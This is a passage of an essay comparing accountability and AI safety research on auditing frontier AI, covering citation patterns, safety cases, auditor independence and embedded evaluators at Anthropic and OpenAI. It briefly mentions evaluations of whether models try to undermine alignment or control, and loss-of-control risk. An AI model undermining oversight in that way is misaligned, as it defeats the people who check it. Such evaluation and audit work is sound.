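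Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the fields are growing more alike. They used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and compared each year's papers with the average of the other field. Safety papers had moved towards the ethics average, but not the other way round. This could have happened because safety researchers took up the older field's questions or because they arrived at those questions independently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. Both fields also turned to large language models during these years, which would have given their abstracts more shared vocabulary anyway.

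The study used a single annotator, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have chosen other categories. The selection of organisations also affects what counts as typical safety research. Most importantly, titles and abstracts don't contain references, so we can't infer from the growing similarity whether papers credited earlier work. Together, the two studies describe fields with overlapping subjects and partly separate circles of authors. Both reinvention and borrowing can easily happen under these conditions.

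### Ten older works and one reference list

A direct test of credit would check many safety papers on auditing to see which accountability works each one cites. A single paper can only illustrate the method, but *Frontier AI Auditing* is a good choice because it is long and recent, with 330 references. It is probably more likely than most safety papers to credit accountability work, because some of its authors, such as Stephen Casper and A. Feder Cooper, have published at FAccT, and nearly fifty people could have noticed a missing reference.

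Ten accountability works make a reasonable checklist. All were public by 2024, well before January 2026. Seven deal with audits:

- *Auditing Algorithms*, by Sandvig and colleagues (2014);
- *Actionable Auditing*, by Raji and Buolamwini (2019), on what companies did after researchers publicly named their biased products;
- *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji and co-authors (2020), on audits inside a company;
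- *Towards Algorithm Auditing*, by Koshiyama and co-authors (2021);
- *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022);
- *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and co-authors (2022), on audits by third parties;
- *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, by Birhane and co-authors (2024).

Two more papers are about documentation: *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and co-authors, and the 2019 paper on model cards. The tenth, *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Jacobs and Wallach, is about whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

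Brundage and colleagues cite four of the ten papers: *Actionable Auditing*, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, *Who Audits the Auditors?* and *Outsider Oversight*. At least some of these safety researchers therefore knew of the earlier work on audits, which rules out a simple version of the reinvention story in which nobody in the field had heard of it.

The six absences are harder to interpret. Brundage and colleagues do not cite *Measurement and Fairness*, but they do cite a 2025 paper on the same theme by Jacobs, Wallach and others. In a strict count, *Measurement and Fairness* would get no credit, although readers can trace it through the later paper. The references also include two Google and OpenAI documents called "model cards", but not the paper that introduced the term. This looks like a case of Merton's obliteration by incorporation.

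Nine of the 330 entries name FAccT or AIES as the venue, and three of those nine share a co-author with *Frontier AI Auditing*. But a program searching for conference names would miss *Outsider Oversight*, which came out at AIES but is listed as a preprint. A program searching for Raji's name would count a 2021 paper on benchmarks twice, because the list contains it twice. A large automated study of citations between the fields would have to clean up thousands of entries like these.

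### Credit for particular ideas

Some works in the reference list are cited as evidence rather than as the source of a proposal. For example, Brundage and colleagues cite *Actionable Auditing* to support the claim that developers sometimes fix problems that outsiders find. That is a proper use of the paper, but it doesn't show where their own plan for audits came from.

They credit earlier work mostly in footnote 7, at the start of their proposals. They write that their vision "builds on prior work" and name eight publications. Three are on the checklist: *Who Audits the Auditors?* (which they describe as a field scan), *Outsider Oversight* and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The others include a 2024 FAccT paper that models AI audits on financial ones, a study of safety engineering for machine learning, and a 2023 proposal for outside scrutiny of frontier models. The acknowledgement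 is explicit and reasonably generous, but this single note covers eight design principles and some thirty pages of recommendations. Readers would have to read all eight publications to find out which one first proposed a given safeguard.

Individual passages of the proposal differ a good deal in whom they credit:

| Subject of the passage | Works cited for the main idea |
|---|---|
| Auditors' conflicts of interest | Costanza-Chock and colleagues |
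| Blurred responsibility when several firms share an audit | Four works on accountability and responsibility, from 1996 to 2023 |
| How deep auditors' access should go | Five papers from 2023 to 2025 on access to models |
| A board to oversee the auditors | Documents from the American board that oversees company accounts, and a book on private standard-setting |

To prevent conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards, including public registers of interests and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They describe these as mechanisms from "established assurance regimes", but cite *Who Audits the Auditors?* for them. In the next sentence they add that such measures are standard in finance and cite the accounting board's rules. So an old practice seems to have reached them at least partly through an accountability paper, and they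 credited both. This is adaptation with a common ancestor, but a reader who saw only the reference to the accounting board would have taken it for common ancestry alone.

In its passage on access, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, says that higher levels of assurance will probably require access to a model's output probabilities, weights or internal activations, or permission to modify the model. It cites five papers in support, one of which, by Casper and co-authors, appeared at FAccT. Each of the five has Casper, Ben Bucknall or Robert Trager among its authors, and all three also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. There is nothing improper about this, since they have written much of the recent research on the subject. But when experts cite their own latest statement of an idea, readers are one step further from any earlier source. To find out whether they drew on older accountability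 research, a reader has to check the references of all five papers.

The passages cite no accountability research on oversight of the auditors themselves. For the board that would set standards and inspect auditors' work, Brundage and colleagues rely mainly on the accounting board's own documents. Those citations are enough credit for copying a real institution, unless accountability researchers had already proposed a similar board for AI, because applying the model to a new industry is an idea in its own right. *Outsider Oversight* is the obvious place to look for such a proposal, since footnote 7 describes the kind of work it represents as designing third-party audits from a survey of practice in other industries.

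In the remaining passage in the table, Brundage and colleagues warn that nobody may take responsibility when several organisations carry out an audit together. They cite Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article on accountability in a computerised society and a 2022 FAccT paper that she wrote with Cooper and others. Cooper also co-wrote another of the four works cited. As with Casper and access, a co-author seems to have brought in the references. If older work usually gets cited this way, the co-authorship data matter more than they first appeared to, because papers without such a co-author would be the most likely to miss it. Testing this would require a larger set of reference lists.

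Daniel Ho is another researcher who has carried a subject from accountability research into AI safety. He co-wrote *Outsider Oversight* with Raji in 2022. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) applied one experimental method to a classic accountability problem, estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, and to a typical safety problem, detecting when a language model lies. They write that earlier research on fairness, manipulation and lie detection had studied problems of access "largely in isolation". Their related-work section cites studies of bias, auditors' access and deceptive models within a page of each other.

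## What both communities took from older professions

Safety and accountability papers largely cite the same industries, tools and disasters, as we would expect if both communities copied from the same professions. But accountability researchers had also worked out how to adapt those tools to algorithms, and no older profession could have supplied those adaptations.

### An audit built from other industries' parts

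In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed an audit for a company to run on its own product before launch. The nine authors, eight of whom worked at Google, first reviewed practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance, and then set out five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. To show how the stages work, they imagined a consultancy with two clients. One wants software to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes the picture when a customer smiles.

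During scoping, auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could hurt. The nearest model is the medical-device industry, where a product's intended use determines how tightly its maker must control the design. Tongue depressors are in the lowest risk class and deep brain implants in the highest. Raji and colleagues point out that the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different risks. They also took the ethics review board from biomedical research, and the social impact assessment from the study of how new developments and policies affect communities.

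In mapping, auditors record who is building the system and how it might fail. The main tool for this is failure modes and effects analysis, which engineers in aerospace and several other industries use to look for foreseeable failures in a proposed design. For the child abuse software, a false alarm could break up a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child dead. The smile detector could exclude autistic customers, or people from cultures where one doesn't smile for photographs. Auditors also interview engineers and others close to the project, a method that Raji and colleagues based on audits in finance and healthcare.

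During artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to see whether the developers have produced the required documents. The checklist comes from aerospace, as does the warning that yes-or-no questions encourage box-ticking. The documents include model cards, which several of the same researchers had introduced a year earlier, and datasheets, which describe the training data and are modeled on the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with components.

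The auditors use the failure analysis to choose what to test first. They then try to make the system fail, much as security testers do, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.

In the final stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on remedies with the engineers. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces but abandon the child abuse project. The auditors gather the records into an "algorithmic design history file", modelled on the file that device makers must keep to show they followed the required procedures.

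These tools needed substantial changes. As far as Raji and colleagues knew, nobody had used failure analysis to study ethical risks in large AI products. Aerospace and device makers write down detailed requirements, so an auditor can trace a fault back to the requirement it violates, but AI developers work in quick revisions and may never have written the requirement down. The version of the history file for algorithms also has to show that development followed the company's ethical values. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and noted that in aviation and pharmaceuticals internal audits are only one of several required checks.

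### Thirteen American audit programmes

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined outside checks and complained that policy on algorithmic accountability had "neglected the lessons from non-algorithmic domains". Their main target was laws and policy proposals that concentrated on internal audits and barely covered how outsiders could take part, rather than work like the 2020 framework, which Raji had helped to write. Two of Raji's three co-authors, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, were at Stanford's law school.

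They described thirteen American audit programmes and classed ten as third-party, including the yearly audits of public companies' accounts, laboratory tests of children's toys, certification of organic farms and inspections of nursing homes. They used the term more loosely than Costanza-Chock and colleagues, because they counted auditors whom the audited company hires and pays.

The comparison covered five design features, including auditors' independence and their access to information. Nearly all the programmes gave auditors a specific standard to apply, and all gave them some confidential information, which outsiders investigating AI products had struggled to get. Wherever a company chose and paid its own third-party auditor, the auditor had to be accredited. Raji and colleagues concluded that the label "third-party" guarantees very little, because an audit may be no different from an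 internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see, and if little happens afterwards.

Raji and colleagues collected studies of which features improve audits, and these did not always favour stricter rules. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made such inspectors more accurate and consistent. But several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on their quality, and very detailed accounting standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgment. Raji and colleagues therefore preferred accreditation to government licences for AI auditors, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service and demand for AI audits was likely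 to grow.

### Four domains and five lessons

Brundage and colleagues did a similar survey of other industries in 2026. They drew on four domains: food and consumer product safety; safety-critical engineering and aviation; penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its computer systems; and financial auditing. In a table in their proposal, they attribute five principles to these domains. Accountability researchers had already drawn something like each principle from an older field.

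| Principle | Domains credited by Brundage and colleagues | Earlier version in accountability research |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | Financial auditing, aviation | Raji and colleagues, 2022: evidence from accounting, car inspections and supply chains |
| Several layers of checks | Food safety, aviation, consumer products | Raji and colleagues, 2020: internal audits as one check among several, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals |
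| Continuous monitoring | Safety-critical systems, consumer products | Raji and colleagues, 2020: the risk assessments that device makers keep updating |
| Adversarial testing | Penetration testing | Raji and colleagues, 2020: attempts to make a system fail, as in security testing |
| Assessment of the whole organisation | Safety-critical systems, financial auditing | Raji and colleagues, 2020: staff interviews, as in finance and healthcare |

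The two fields' sources only partly overlapped. Medical devices, which supplied much of the 2020 framework, are not among the four domains. Brundage and colleagues also drew lessons that the earlier papers lack. One comes from 2008, when a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with melamine. The formula put thousands of babies in hospital, and Chinese consumers distrusted the country's milk for at least a decade. The lesson for AI is that one company's failure can damage a whole industry, so competitors share an interest in paying for better tests. These differences suggest that Brundage and colleagues studied the older industries directly rather than just copying an earlier list.

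The two fields may use the same disaster differently. In 2020, Raji and colleagues mentioned the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a reminder that safety work is never finished. Brundage and colleagues focus on who certified the aircraft, and report that Boeing certified 96% of its parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests said managers put undue pressure on them. So although the table credits independence partly to aviation, the industry mainly contributes an example of what happens without it.

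Both communities took the idea of examining the whole organisation from Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems. The 2020 framework by Raji and colleagues uses her observation that each team's decision can be correct by that team's own standards and still contribute to a failure when the decisions interact. The 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues cites her textbook on system safety.

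### Safety cases

Safety cases, which argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, come from engineering. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram with a broad claim at the top, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe". Narrower claims below it cover each hazard and how the developers have controlled it, and the test results and other evidence go at the bottom.

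In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace how safety cases moved into AI safety. They identify two early examples from 2024, *Safety Cases* by Joshua Clymer and co-authors and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* by Buhl and co-authors. Both papers credit engineering. Clymer and co-authors introduce the safety case as a method from six British industries. Buhl and co-authors cite the Ministry of Defence for their definition and mention nuclear power, aviation and self-driving vehicles.

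The idea was adopted quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its staff have since drafted templates for particular risks. The *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, both rely on the two papers to define the term. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review those that companies write.

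The borrowers named their source, so this is not reinvention. Feakins and colleagues complain that they left out much of the method. Engineers begin a safety case early in development and revise it until they retire the system, but Clymer and co-authors concentrated on whether to deploy a finished model for a set period. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not simply because they didn't crash in tests. They also found a template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack but omits the argument that should connect the evidence to the claim.

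Clymer and co-authors suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The *International AI Safety Report* cited them for this recommendation. But the British Ministry of Defence had already considered risk cases and rejected them, and their inventors had meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Someone who had learned the method from British defence engineers would probably have known this. The recommendation may still be a good one, since a company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to leave out unfavourable evidence.

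Feakins and colleagues work at a centre for safe AI at the University of York and argue as members of the older profession, so one would expect them to value its methods. They concede that many of its quantitative techniques may not work for frontier AI, and that later safety papers do discuss development, if briefly. Their criticism is most persuasive where it concerns organisations. In a paper on open problems with safety cases, Hilton and co-authors imply that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think that culture matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. Their view is closer to what Brundage and colleagues learned from the same branch of engineering.

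Christopher Burr and David Leslie had already brought this kind of argument into AI ethics with *Ethical Assurance* (2022), in which a project team argues, with evidence, that its system meets an ethical goal such as fairness. The definitions of a safety case that Feakins and colleagues quote from Clymer and Buhl's 2024 papers cite work on defence, healthcare and other industries, but not Burr and Leslie. The papers may credit them elsewhere. Even if they don't, both pairs of authors could have learned the method from safety engineers, so a shared source is enough to explain the resemblance.

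### Adapting the same practice twice

Layered checks, continuous monitoring and adversarial testing are standard practice in several industries, so a shared source is a good explanation for them too. It is a weaker explanation for the principle that auditors should examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error." Raji and colleagues had used the same term in 2020, quoting a paper by Andrew Selbst and co-authors about people who treat fairness as a property of software apart from its social setting. The term's meaning has shifted, and someone could coin it independently, but accountants and aircraft engineers are not its obvious source. The principle probably reached Brundage and colleagues partly through accountability research, even though their table credits engineering and finance.

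The proposal for a board to oversee AI auditors draws on financial auditing. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of public companies. In 2022 Raji and colleagues argued that its record supported a similar board for AI. The AI board would set the scope and standards of audits, discipline auditors who broke the rules and perhaps vet those who wanted access to AI systems. They also wanted a database of audit reports, available at least in summary.

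Brundage and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement in 2026. Their board would develop standards, certify auditors, inspect audits and revoke credentials. An oversight body might also run a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Accountancy explains why both proposals include a board, and perhaps why they include a public database, since American investors can already look up a company's filings and auditor online. But accountability researchers, not accountants, worked out how to apply these institutions to AI, and they did so four years before Brundage and colleagues.

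Brundage and colleagues acknowledged *Outsider Oversight* in general terms, but relied mainly on the accounting board's own documents for this proposal. The two papers cite different articles by Don Moore and Max Bazerman, who study how conflicts of interest bias auditors. Brundage and colleagues seem to have searched at least some of the accounting literature again, when they could have started from the earlier review.

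The second search produced a scale for grading how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, which neither of the earlier papers proposes. Brundage and colleagues noticed that financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. They concluded that AI auditors must either state plainly that they have not ruled out some kinds of deception or get unusually deep access and test much harder. This reasoning supports their scale, which has four AI Assurance Levels.

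## Auditor independence

A company can weaken an audit by picking the auditor, paying the auditor, deciding what the auditor may examine, or editing the report before publication. By 2022, accountability researchers had collected evidence on all four problems. In late 2026, evaluators from the safety field moved into the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements that had to address the same problems.

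### Five decisions in designing an audit

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared audit programmes on five features:

- target and scope, meaning how somebody chooses what to audit and by which criteria;
- independence, including who selects and pays the auditor;
- privileges, such as access to confidential records and protection against retaliation;
- professional standards, meaning how auditors qualify and what rules they follow;
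- action after the audit, such as repairs or publication.

Raji and colleagues suggested a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, to help auditors choose targets. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predict how they will do at their next inspection. But residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about the state of their streets, so auditors who rely on complaints will miss some problems. Raji and colleagues also wanted auditors to ask narrow questions, because an auditor can hardly answer "Is there bias?" but may be able to say whether an advertising platform breaks a particular section of the Fair Housing Act.

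Algorithmic accountability researchers had more evidence for auditor independence than for their other ideas. Esther Duflo and co-authors ran a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and rechecked some of their readings, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. Other studies support the same conclusion, though. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and emissions-testing garages with more services to sell are more likely to pass cars that should fail.

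Across nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were also more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Studies of rotating auditors, the obvious remedy, have had mixed results because new auditors need time to learn how a company works.

Raji and colleagues concluded that a regulator or accrediting body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, by contrast, described auditors as independent even though the platforms would choose and pay them.

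### What auditors reported in 2022

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some part in AI auditing, interviewed ten leaders in the field, and received 152 survey responses. Many of the auditors' complaints were about what happened after they found a problem. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 said they had no commitment from the audited company to fix problems by a set date, and 16 said they could not publish a report. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the company never made.

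When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and only four linked to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing. Yet 82% of respondents thought the law should require disclosure, though they were about evenly divided on whether it should cover full results or only key figures.

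Auditors inside companies had no trouble getting data or technical access, but 58% of contractors and 50% of third-party auditors, who had no contract, had trouble. A contract therefore seems to have given auditors little extra access, although the survey reached only 16 contractors and 11 third-party auditors. Contractors also had more difficulty publishing than third-party auditors, half of whom said they always disclosed their results.

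Two disputes over hiring software show how a company can influence an audit even when the auditors are competent. Pymetrics, whose "third-party" label had provoked the open letter from FAccT members, helped frame the auditors' questions in its "cooperative audit". Its competitor HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which read HireVue's documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the report. The HireVue complaint is mainly about the client, since an auditor can do honest work and still lose control of how the public hears about it.

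The survey also shows that accountability researchers disagreed about oversight. Raji and colleagues proposed a board to supervise auditors, but respondents ranked formal accreditation of auditors and a central body to oversee AI systems among their lowest priorities for regulation. Nearly three quarters wanted several agencies to regulate audits, each in its own industry. Safety researchers who read the earlier literature would have found the proposed board still under debate.

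### Rules and assurance levels for frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues want financial disclosure, waiting periods, and standard terms of engagement. The standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would define their own measures, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. These rules address the same pressures that Raji and colleagues found on accountants and car inspectors.

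The proposals differ more on payment. Raji and colleagues saw significant benefits in a central fund or an auditor chosen by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but do not make any one of them a condition of independence. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* is closer to Raji and colleagues' view. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce. A common fund would weaken the link between a company's money and its auditor's opinion. The industry would still have influence if the companies also controlled the fund, and the article suggests that their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, should start it.

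The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in what auditors can see and what they could miss:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. They might find that a safeguard fails, but could easily miss a problem elsewhere in the company or a bad result that it withheld.
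- AAL-2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at the organisation. Auditors have a better chance of noticing that staff don't follow the company's safety policy, but still cannot rule out a determined deception.
- AAL-3 would have auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. It would make concealment harder without excluding it.
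- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, so even a good audit in 2026 relies partly on the company's honesty. The levels also don't measure independence, since someone with excellent access, such as an employee, may not be free to publish.

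Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready to talk about auditing. She argues that companies seldom make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. An auditor therefore has little to check the company against and must rely on judgment. Raji and colleagues had given a related warning that a vague mandate produces results nobody can interpret. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that outsiders can dispute the judgment.

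Neither of the two proposed boards for overseeing auditors exists, and they would differ in form. Raji and colleagues would place theirs in a public agency or make it a separate public-interest institution. The board could require auditors to rotate and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit, which they expect would keep pace with the industry. The government would give final approval to its standards.

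Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. Transluce, a nonprofit, will use AEF-1 to document the conditions under which it works at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Such a record lets readers see where a company limited the assessment. A regulator could remove those limits, but the record gives nobody the power to do so.

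### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Safety researchers at Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. A model may do harm before then, while the company is using it internally. The danger also depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't examine by questioning the model.

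Anthropic adopted this approach in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has "employee-like access" and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't make all its safety information public because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

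Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment avoids the most familiar conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for the material it assesses.

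METR had already worked under stricter terms, which gave Anthropic the right to veto its review or redact any part of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic used neither right, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The new terms removed the veto, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

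Anthropic cut far more after giving up its veto than before, probably because the later team had more access. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later team saw extensive data that the company keeps private. Deeper access gives evaluators better grounds for their conclusions, but it also gives the company more to remove, so readers may be able to check less of the argument.

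METR published its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Neither Pymetrics nor HireVue gave readers of its audit an equivalent account of what it had held back.

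A month before the arrangement began, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded that METR was not a meaningful check. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic answers part of the first objection, since these ties evidently didn't prevent an unwelcome conclusion, but it doesn't answer the second. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't dismiss their supervisors.

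OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. In September 2026 the company set out seven principles for outside assessors, including one that gives it time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such delays are common in computer security, where early publication could help attackers. They also give a company time to prepare its public response. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

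Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, and whether OpenAI could detect this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the disclosure terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

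Of the other assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire and METR both count as outside evaluators under either Anthropic's or OpenAI's name for the role, although Goodfire mainly advises OpenAI and METR mainly checks it.

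OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and calls the pilot a first step towards a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Accountability research gives reason to worry about auditors working inside the companies they audit. Besides the lenient supplier inspectors, Raji and colleagues cited a study in which credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. But auditors who spend months inside a company will understand its systems better than a team that visits for a week. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which limit financial conflicts of interest but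 can't stop auditors from coming to like the people they work with.

### Is Transluce a third party?

The Transluce pilot is a good test of the accountability definitions because Transluce has published the pilot's terms in detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks, from early December 2026, to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks, but pays no fee. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access.

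Transluce has an agreement with OpenAI that governs its access, its staff and what it may publish. This makes it a second party under the strict definition from Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which doesn't count anyone with an obligation to the company as a third party, even if they are unpaid. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a later paper on audits in Europe, makes much the same distinction and classes contractors as second parties.

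Raji and colleagues allow a third-party auditor to work under contract, but call people "external" only if they have no employment or contractual ties. In their terms, the pilot could be both a third-party audit and internal oversight. They noted this confusion and took it as a reason to examine the arrangements of each audit.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. This limit is the arrangement that matters most to readers of an audit report. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests detected deception in a released model but missed it in the internal one, it could publish only the first result. The report could be accurate and still mislead readers who took it as an assessment of OpenAI's testing in general. Because results about internal models can't be published, the absence of bad ones is no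 evidence that those models are safe.

Transluce has tried to reduce this danger. It will report which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined and how this affected its conclusions, and it can say whether redactions mattered. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. The committee can act on findings that the public never sees, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had.

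Some safety evaluations meet the strict definition. METR lists its 2025 assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". Those companies could not choose the evaluators or edit their findings. But they also gave METR no private information, so it could not have checked their internal safety practices. Second-party reports are therefore still worth using, provided the reader checks the terms of the evaluation before reading its conclusions.

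### Reviewers who work for the company

Internal reviewers risk their jobs as well as their access. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team and had co-written the 2020 framework for internal audits with Raji. In November 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru set conditions for staying, then left in early December and said Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation, that the paper ignored relevant research, and that the authors had not allowed enough time for internal review.

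Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after she had publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru. She had reportedly searched her work messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Raji and colleagues cited the Google dismissals as evidence of conflicts of interest in internal audits, but did not give Google's account.

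OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

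Both companies blamed the researchers' conduct, while the researchers believed the companies were responding to their criticism or their work on safety. Outsiders can't tell who is right from public statements, and a few disputed cases can't establish how often companies punish reviewers. But in these cases the employer wrote the policy, judged whether the employee had followed it and could end the job, so a reviewer's good faith could not make up for the lack of independence.

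The OpenAI case also matters for outside evaluators, who need employees to talk to them. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced assessments in which Apollo may need the company's formal attestation before it can publish what employees say. This requirement may prevent errors and protect staff from careless quotation, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people best placed to contradict the company.

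Raji and colleagues had described a similar weakness in audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Managers at the audited businesses screened the auditors' information and interviews beforehand, and the audits missed several major violations. Raji and colleagues thought auditors might need protection against retaliation, among other privileges, and their survey of American programmes included one for aviation whistleblowers.

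### What each version adds and leaves out

Accountability researchers often pictured the auditor as a journalist, academic or campaign group that the company would rather keep out. In AI safety, Brundage and colleagues instead picture a professional whose secure access to confidential material normally requires the company's cooperation.

| | Accountability research | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
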